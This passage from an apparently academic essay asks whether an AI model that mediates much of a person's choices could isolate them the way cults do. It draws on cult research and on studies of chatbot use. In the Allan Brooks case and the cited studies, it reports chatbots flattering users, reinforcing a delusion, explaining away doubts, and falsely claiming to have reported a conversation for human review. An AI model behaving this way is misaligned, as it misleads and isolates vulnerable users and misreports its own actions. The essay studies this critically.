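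The drop-out rates are also weak evidence about long periods of encapsulation, because most of Galanter's dropouts had experienced two days of it. Barker's later research provides a harder test because it includes people who grew up in the Unification Church. A large majority of the first cohort have left. Even a childhood inside the group evidently did not fix their outlook permanently, although some may have had plenty of contact with outsiders at school.

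Deprogramming also used physical encapsulation, locking people away from everyone who shared their faith. Barker reports that they often returned to their movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusting their parents. If that is typical, isolation does little to persuade people who have no affection for those isolating them.

Greil and Rudy take a position between the two sides. They agree that the setting matters, because groups that want to change people surround them with supporters and keep critics away. But they think this works the same way anyone picks up their friends' views, with no special psychological technique. People can choose to join and still be influenced by whom the group lets them talk to. That seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, though how much difference the isolation makes is still unknown.

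### Time with the group and the loss of dissenters

Encapsulation involves more than spending a lot of time with a group. Greil and Rudy compared case studies of ten religious groups and found that the two don't always occur together. They concluded that intensive involvement was important in all ten, although their table records no evidence of this for the Mormons. Converts had lost or lacked close outside ties in only six of the groups.

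Those six included all five of the groups that the public regarded as deviant, such as Hare Krishna and the Unification Church. The sixth, an occult church whose members had never had many close ties, was the only one from the five more respectable groups. Respectable groups may differ because they have less to fear from a recruit's parents. Relatives who approve of the new faith can even help with the conversion.

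These are yes-or-no judgments based on other people's fieldwork, and the researchers defined their terms differently. Still, some of the cases are hard to explain if time and isolation are the same thing. The table also includes Daytop and a Christian commune in an American city, which Harris (1973) describes under an invented name in *Urban Place Fellowship*.

| Group | Much contact among members | Close outside ties cut or absent |
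|---|---|---|
| Daytop, for newcomers | Yes | Yes |
| Hare Krishna | Yes | Yes |
| A UFO cult | No | Yes |
| Crusade House, a fundamentalist residence | Yes | No |
| Urban Place Fellowship | Yes | No |

The UFO cult discouraged close relationships among its members but required them to make its aims the centre of their lives, and they lost their ties to outsiders. Members of Crusade House kept their outside ties even though they lived together.

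The Fellowship is the clearest example of closeness without isolation. When Harris last visited, its 56 adults and 70 children lived in twelve neighbouring buildings. They pooled their wages, ate together once a week and shared their cars. But most of the single adults, and usually one partner in each couple, worked in the city as teachers, social workers, engineers or garbage collectors, and most of the children went to public schools. Harris argued that this combination helped members act on their own judgment at work, because the group supported them if colleagues disapproved and the city exposed them to other ways of living. He based this on five weeks of visits and only some observations of members' working lives, so the idea is promising but unproven.

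A group encapsulates its members by cutting them off from people who might disagree with it and whose disagreement would matter. Long hours with the group can contribute, since they leave less time for sceptical friends. But someone who spends 14 hours a day with fellow members and rings a sceptical friend every night is less encapsulated than someone who spends six hours a day with them and has no such friend to ring.

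Counting phone calls would not settle the matter either, because encapsulation can also be ideological. One of Lofland and Stark's converts, a soldier in Oklahoma, wrote to his family about his new faith, and his mother replied that he was a fanatic. He was deeply hurt at first, but then decided that he now knew a little of the rejection his Master had suffered, and her letter became one more reason to believe. To find out whether someone like him is encapsulated, a researcher would have to ask who has recently told him he is wrong, and whether anything they said could have changed his mind.

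## Whether some share would amount to encapsulation

An assistant cannot send back a mother's letter or insist on coming along for a walk. If it could still change someone as Daytop changed its newcomers, the likeliest reason would be how much of the person's thinking passed through it. That suggests an argument for a threshold:

1. High-demand groups change members by having most of their deliberation pass through the group.
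2. An assistant could mediate as large a share of someone's deliberation.
3. The size of the share produces the change. The exclusion of dissenters, affection for the group and penalties for disobedience do not.
4. So above some share, an assistant would change a person as such a group does.

A rising share could come to amount to encapsulation without a sudden break, just as people get drunk without any single sip making the difference. But anyone who names a threshold, such as 50%, needs a reason to prefer it to 40% or 60%, and a sudden break at that point would provide one.

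### How groups change their members

Rudy and Greil argue that encapsulation matters because keeping outsiders away leaves room for what they call the "chief dynamic", intensive interaction with people who confirm the newcomer's emerging view of himself and the world. After comparing ten religious groups, Greil and Rudy likewise judged only two of Lofland and Stark's seven conditions indispensable: this interaction, and affection for members, which they found in eight of the groups.

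But people can interact without deliberating. Those who sing, cook and clean together all day may decide very little, and the comparison doesn't measure how many of a member's choices passed through the group. High-demand groups also take choices away. A Daytop newcomer didn't decide which job to do or whether to phone his parents, so he may have deliberated less than he had on the street, much as Ana deliberates less once an agent books her holiday.

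We can avoid this problem by counting the choices that the group makes for a member as choices that pass through it, as we did for the consultation rate. Nearly all of the newcomer's choices would then pass through Daytop. That seems fair, and it makes the first premise plausible for residential groups, though nobody has measured the share. Even a very large share doesn't guarantee a change of mind, since most people who attended the Unification Church's workshops never joined, and active members of the UFO cult kept doubting their leaders' view of the world.

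### Whether an assistant could mediate as much

An assistant can match a group in the share of choices it mediates, because the executive described earlier brings every decision to hers. Matching a group in hours is harder, since the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged under half an hour a day, while members of a commune are with the group all day.

Some people spend much more time with a chatbot than anyone in the trial did. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over 21 days in May 2025, according to a New York Times report that DT Next republished as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. That is 14.3 hours a day, or 89% of a 16-hour waking day, although Brooks was staying up late and waking early, so his waking days were probably longer.

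The 300 hours may overstate how long Brooks spent reading and typing. He wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. Typing his words at 40 a minute would take about 38 hours, and reading ChatGPT's at 240 a minute would take about 69, for a total of 107 hours, or about five a day. The newspaper doesn't explain how it arrived at 300, which could include time he spent thinking about replies or away from the screen. But even five hours is 32% of a waking day, and far more than most people spend deliberating.

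Daytop and an assistant could mediate equal shares of a person's deliberation and still have different effects. Everyone at Daytop pressed the same outlook on a newcomer, while an assistant has no doctrine to teach, and its answers about a job, a party and a recipe needn't promote a single outlook. The answers could still be alike in another way if the assistant tends to agree with whatever the person already thinks.

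### Whether a high share is enough

The third premise is the weakest. In its favour, Greil and Rudy found that converts had lost or lacked close outside ties in only six of the ten groups, so exclusion doesn't seem necessary. But all ten were groups that people had joined, so to show that intensive interaction was responsible, we would need to compare converts with people who interacted just as intensively and didn't convert. Galanter's small workshop study came closest to that comparison. It found that joiners had weaker outside ties, which suggests that potential dissenters do matter.

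Affection and rewards also came with the interaction. Rudy and Greil suspect that after a few years off drugs, members stayed committed to the communities mainly because of acceptance, prestige and employment. Someone who stops using ChatGPT doesn't lose a job or a home.

The most obvious difference is that an assistant doesn't forbid people to talk to others. Ana can ask ChatGPT about the job and then ring her brother. People might still stop ringing, though. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the MIT and OpenAI trial on whom participants said they would choose to talk to about personal issues. Participants answered separate questions about AI and humans, so they could choose both. The table gives the percentages before and after the four weeks, grouped by the topic the researchers had assigned.

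| Assigned topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because the topics were random, the personal conversations probably caused most of the shift in the first row. The drop in people choosing a human wasn't clearly larger in the second row than in the third. These are stated preferences, and nobody recorded whom participants actually turned to. After a month of daily personal conversations with ChatGPT, nearly three quarters still said they would choose a human.

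In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues had people talk for five minutes about an emotional experience, either with an AI or with a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. So talking to people may also make someone more willing to talk to people again.

Another reply is that an agreeable assistant may repeat people's own views back to them, so that they feel they have consulted someone but have heard no other opinion. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people whose chats showed signs of delusion and who had reported psychological harm, or whose relatives had, in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. A language model labelled the 391,562 messages and marked more than 80% of the chatbots' messages as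 sycophantic, according to the paper's text, or more than 70%, according to a chart caption.

Either figure is high, but the category is broad enough to include summarizing what the user has just said, which a good listener also does. The 37.5% of messages in which chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation are harder to defend. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group and chose these people because something had gone wrong, so we can't tell how much less sycophancy other users encounter.

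An assistant's agreement can also lead a user to cut off other people. Sharma and colleagues found Claude users who had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs that Claude had validated. Some ended relationships, moved house or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Someone who leaves a sceptical partner because of such a belief loses a person who would disagree with them, even though no one forbade contact. Dohnány et al. describe a similar pattern, in which a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases reinforce each other while the user becomes more isolated.

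Both replies are reasons to worry about assistants, but neither supports the third premise. They explain how a high share could leave a person without anyone who disagrees. If that is the danger, the share matters mainly as one possible cause of it. An agreeable assistant also only partly resembles a group such as Daytop, which moved newcomers towards its own outlook. The assistant may only make people more certain of the outlook they already have.

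### A couple and a commune member

If a married couple discuss every choice with each other, each has a consultation rate of 100%, and over the years they probably come to think alike. Yet few people would call either of them encapsulated, because they argue, each has to live with the other's mistakes, and their friends and parents talk to them both. If one of them began to keep the other from seeing friends, the rate would still be 100%, but we would judge the marriage very differently.

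A defender of the third premise could answer that the couple do change each other as much as a group changes its members, and that we don't mind because the change is usually benign. That may be true, but it would mean that a high share predicts influence, not that the person won't listen to anyone else.

Suppose a woman lives in a strict commune and has no contact with outsiders, but keeps a hidden phone. Once a week she asks an assistant whether it is normal for a group to want her savings. The assistant mediates perhaps 5% of her deliberation and is her only source of disagreement with the group. If she asked it twice as often, its share would double and she would be less encapsulated, so a warning triggered by a high share would be least likely to go off when she was most isolated.

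The assistant helps only if it disagrees with the group. If she describes the commune as its leaders do and asks how to become less selfish about money, an agreeable assistant may help her hand over the savings.

### Allan Brooks

Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, began by asking ChatGPT to explain pi after his son showed him a video about it. ChatGPT told him that his remarks about mathematics were revolutionary. Over the following days, it persuaded him that they had invented a mathematical framework that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments.

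DT Next describes Brooks as doubting all along, although people often cite the case as one in which a second chatbot made him doubt the first. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. He also told his friends, and his best friend of 20 years replied that Brooks might be onto something. That friend and others were soon caught up in the story.

ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn experts rather than avoid them, and it drafted the messages, which Daytop would hardly have done for a newcomer. He wrote to security professionals and government agencies, but the only reply came from a mathematician who asked for proof. ChatGPT told him that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him. Brooks then told his friend not to mention the discovery to anyone. ChatGPT's explanation resembles ideological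 encapsulation because it turned the lack of interest into evidence for the belief, much as the soldier in Oklahoma did with his mother's letter.

As the silence continued, the explanation stopped satisfying Brooks and he began to doubt his discovery, according to a radio report carried by WAER (2026). He then described it to Google's Gemini, which he used at work, and Gemini rated the chance that it was real as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks confronted ChatGPT, which eventually admitted that the work was false.

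Gemini could help because it was new to the story. The newspaper's reporters later gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the middle of the conversation and asked them to continue it. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. *DelusionEval* (2026) extends this kind of test to 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and finds that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of such spirals. A second assistant may therefore be much more independent when someone describes the idea to it afresh than when they paste in the conversation so far.

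Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the whole transcript. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Nolan (2025) reports Adler's finding that, after Brooks realized what had happened, ChatGPT repeatedly claimed to have reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it could not do. Brooks did write to OpenAI himself, and Adler found the company's replies largely generic. OpenAI responded that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

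Adler also ran some of OpenAI's classifiers on the chats. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, in a sample of 200 messages they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. The whole conversation has more than 5,000 exchanges, so the overall rate could be quite different.

The 300 hours Brooks spent with ChatGPT may have been partly a symptom of mania, so they don't show that this much use was enough to encapsulate a healthy man. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and considered his cannabis use significant. Brooks disagrees about the cannabis, and his therapist didn't think he was psychotic. If he was manic, he might have spent his nights on the theory even without an assistant, though probably with less encouragement.

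Regardless, the case fits the third premise badly. Brooks had friends, sons and colleagues, and he could email experts. But for three weeks he lacked someone who understood the subject, had not already joined in, and was willing to tell him he was wrong. One such answer did more than his 50 appeals to ChatGPT, and it didn't have to come from anyone he knew. WAER describes another man, convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot, who recognized himself while reading a newspaper article about Brooks.

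### Exclusivity

A measure of encapsulation should therefore account for the other people someone consults. One simple measure that does so is exclusivity, the fraction of the choices on which a person consults anyone that they discuss only with the assistant.

Ana consulted someone on four choices. On two of them, both small, she asked only the assistant, so her exclusivity is 2/4, or 50%. Weighted by stakes, those two choices account for 2 of the 14 total points, so her exclusivity is 2/14, or 14%.

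If she hadn't called her brother, her exclusivity would rise to 3/4, or 75%, and the weighted figure to 13/14, or 93%. Her consultation rate would stay at 30%, or 65% with weights, because she would have asked the assistant about the same choices. Exclusivity is the only one of these measures designed to reflect whether she made that call.

Exclusivity ignores the choices that people make alone. Someone who asks an assistant one question a year and decides everything else alone has an exclusivity of 100%. It therefore helps to also report assistant-only choices as a fraction of all choices. For Ana, that fraction is 2/10 (20%), or 2/20 (10%) with weights. Researchers would have to ask people for this information, because transcripts show other advisers only when people happen to mention them.

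Exclusivity also treats every other adviser as equally useful. Brooks would have scored low because he discussed the discovery with friends, even though they had heard about it from him and could not check the mathematics. Ana's brother would be less useful as a second opinion if he had asked the same assistant her question before answering.

### Candidate thresholds

For a regulator or worried parent who wants a single warning level, the table sets it at half for each share. For dependence, it uses a score of 30 on the instrumental part of the LLM-D12 questionnaire, which someone would get by agreeing with all six statements.

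| Measure | Ana | Cut-off | What a person above it does | Who it would misjudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deliberating time | 25% | 50% | Spends most of their deliberating time with the assistant | A woman who lets it settle her divorce in a minute |
| Consultation rate, weighted | 65% | 50% | Takes most of what matters to it | An executive who uses it as one check among several |
| Influence-weighted share | 37.5% | 50% | Moves more than halfway to its advice, averaged over all stakes | Someone whose leanings it always confirms |
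| Instrumental dependence | 20 | 30 | Feels a need for it when deciding | A confident user who asks nobody else |
| Exclusivity, weighted | 14% | 50% | Asks nobody else about most of what they seek advice on | Someone who asks one question a year |

Ana is above one of the five cut-offs, but only if the job counts for more than five small choices. She is below the other four.

None of these measures has data showing a break. Daily use in the MIT and OpenAI trial was too low to reveal one in the time measure at, say, three hours. Shi and colleagues' results come from the same trial, so people's preferences about whom to confide in can shift while an assistant takes up less than 1% of their waking day. OpenAI found that emotional cues were concentrated among a small group of its heaviest voice users, which shows that few people use ChatGPT in that way, but not that the same person changes abruptly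 after some number of hours.

A cut-off in hours would also include people who are already isolated and talk to a chatbot to fill their evenings. Moore and colleagues suggest that extreme time with a chatbot may go along with social isolation, but their logs can't show which came first.

No study has measured the consultation rate or the influence-weighted share across people's real choices and then followed what happened to those people, so there are no data in which to look for a threshold. Studies of advice show that people can change their answer to one question a lot, but they don't show whether someone who does so on most questions becomes harder for friends to reach.

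Dependence has been easier to study, and one set of experiments gives reason not to assume that more of a suspected cause always makes it worse. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted an AI model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Attachment, including sadness when conversations ended, was greatest with moderately warm versions and lower with the warmest.

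This trial varied the model's warmth while participants had roughly the same amount of conversation, so the results don't apply directly to mediated share. The researchers also fitted smooth curves, which would blur any sudden jump.

On exclusivity, Galanter's finding about outside ties is as compatible with a gradual effect as with a threshold. There is some reason to expect that losing the last outside adviser matters most. Suppose each person Ana consults has a 30% chance of spotting a mistake, independently of the others. With three advisers, 34% of her mistakes get through, with two, 49%, with one, 70%, and with none, all of them. Losing the last adviser adds the most risk, but the risk still rises gradually as advisers are lost.

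### How a break could arise

A real break could come from feedback. Imagine a man who wrongly believes that his colleagues are plotting against him. Each conversation with an assistant that agrees raises his confidence by 1 point, and each conversation with a friend who disagrees lowers it by 3. If a share *s* of his conversations about the plot are with the assistant, the average change per conversation is:

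*s* − 3(1 − *s*) = 4*s* − 3

His confidence falls until he gives up the belief if the share is below 75%, and rises until he is certain if it is above. The difference between 74% and 76% could then determine whether he keeps his job.

The numbers are invented, and the result changes with them. If the assistant disagrees one time in ten, and its disagreement has as much effect as a friend's, the break moves to 83%. If it disagrees three times in ten, his confidence falls even if he talks to nobody else, so there is no break. If his friends agree with him, as Brooks's did, a fully agreeable assistant makes him more confident at every share. So even if each person has a threshold, it will depend on the assistant and the friends, and a single figure for everyone would be wrong for most people.

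Such thresholds would also be hard to see in averages. If people's thresholds were spread evenly between 20% and 100%, the proportion of people past their own threshold would rise in a straight line over that range, even though each person changed suddenly.

### A study that could find one

To look for a break, researchers would have to vary the share themselves, at several levels, and measure whether people become harder to correct. It would be wrong to push people towards total reliance on an assistant, but they could recruit adults who already bring it nearly every choice and reduce their use by different amounts:

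1. Randomly assign participants to use an assistant for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their choices for six months, using a weighted version of the coin toss described earlier, with the same right to override it.
2. Ask a random half of the people at each level to discuss every important choice with a person as well. If the third premise is right, this should make no difference at a given share.
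3. Every month, ask who has told them in the past two weeks that they were wrong about something important, and whether they reconsidered.
4. Every month, set a few harmless factual questions on which the assistant supports a wrong answer and someone the participant trusts presents good evidence against it. Measure how far the participant moves towards the evidence, using the weight of advice.
5. Use experience sampling to check what share each participant actually reached.

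The analysis would compare a straight line with a model that allows a jump:

outcome = a + b × share + c × (1 if share is above k, otherwise 0)

Here *k* is the position of the break and *c* is its size. The comparison should also include smooth curves, because Kirk and colleagues' results show that a response can rise and then fall. The model with the jump should count as evidence of a break only if it predicts the results of participants the researchers left out when fitting it.

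With 400 people at each level, or 2,400 in all, the study would have nearly a 90% chance of telling a straight line from a jump between 60% and 80% of 0.3 standard deviations, which is moderately small compared with how much people vary. Testing for a break separately in people who also consult another person and in people who don't would take about twice as many participants. Kirk and colleagues recruited 3,534 people for their two trials, so a study of that size is ambitious but feasible.

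The study could still miss the most important kind of break. People who get into difficulty when an assistant mediates 80% of their deliberation, and then go on to 100%, may not recover until the share falls to 30%, because they have lost touch with friends in the meantime. To see whether individuals change suddenly, researchers would need to move each person through several levels, and six monthly measurements would be too few to distinguish a break from a bad month. Cases like Brooks's may also be so rare that even 5,000 participants would include none.

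### A profile of conditions

Researchers could ask whether five conditions that follow from the cases so far hold together, instead of looking for one number. The conditions are that one source mediates most of a person's consequential choices, the person consults nobody else about most of those choices, nobody independent challenges what the source tells them, the person explains away any challenges that do arrive, and the person would lose a lot by leaving the source.

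| Case | Large share | Nobody else consulted | No independent challenge | Challenges explained away | Costly to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytop newcomer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Daytop encouraged it | Often |
| Couple who discuss everything | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Executive | Yes | Yes | No, her deputy can object | Unknown | No |
| Brooks before he asked Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | At first | Unclear |
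| Ana | Yes, with weights | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The conditions differ in importance, so adding up the answers would be a mistake. The couple and the executive each meet two, and neither seems encapsulated. Rudy and Greil's definition depends most on whether a person has sustained contact with people who might contradict the source. A lack of such contact is more serious when the share is large, because more of the person's life then depends on one adviser whom nobody contradicts.

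The unknowns in Ana's row are informative too. The record of her day includes the minutes, the stakes and the weight of the advice, but a researcher would still have to ask her whether her brother told her anything she didn't want to hear.

A profile replaces one arbitrary cut-off with five, and a researcher who sees the results first can choose the combination that produces the most alarming result. People may also be poor judges of whether they explain away objections, because someone who does it well will feel that the objections were weak. People close to them may notice sooner. One man told 404 Media that talking to a friend whom ChatGPT had convinced of a strange idea was like talking to "a cult member". But friends can also be wrong, and they might describe someone with an unpopular but correct opinion the same way.

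Even so, a profile can show changes that a share does not. When Brooks read Gemini's answer, ChatGPT's share of his deliberation over the previous three weeks hardly changed, but he finally had a source outside the conversation that contradicted what ChatGPT had told him.
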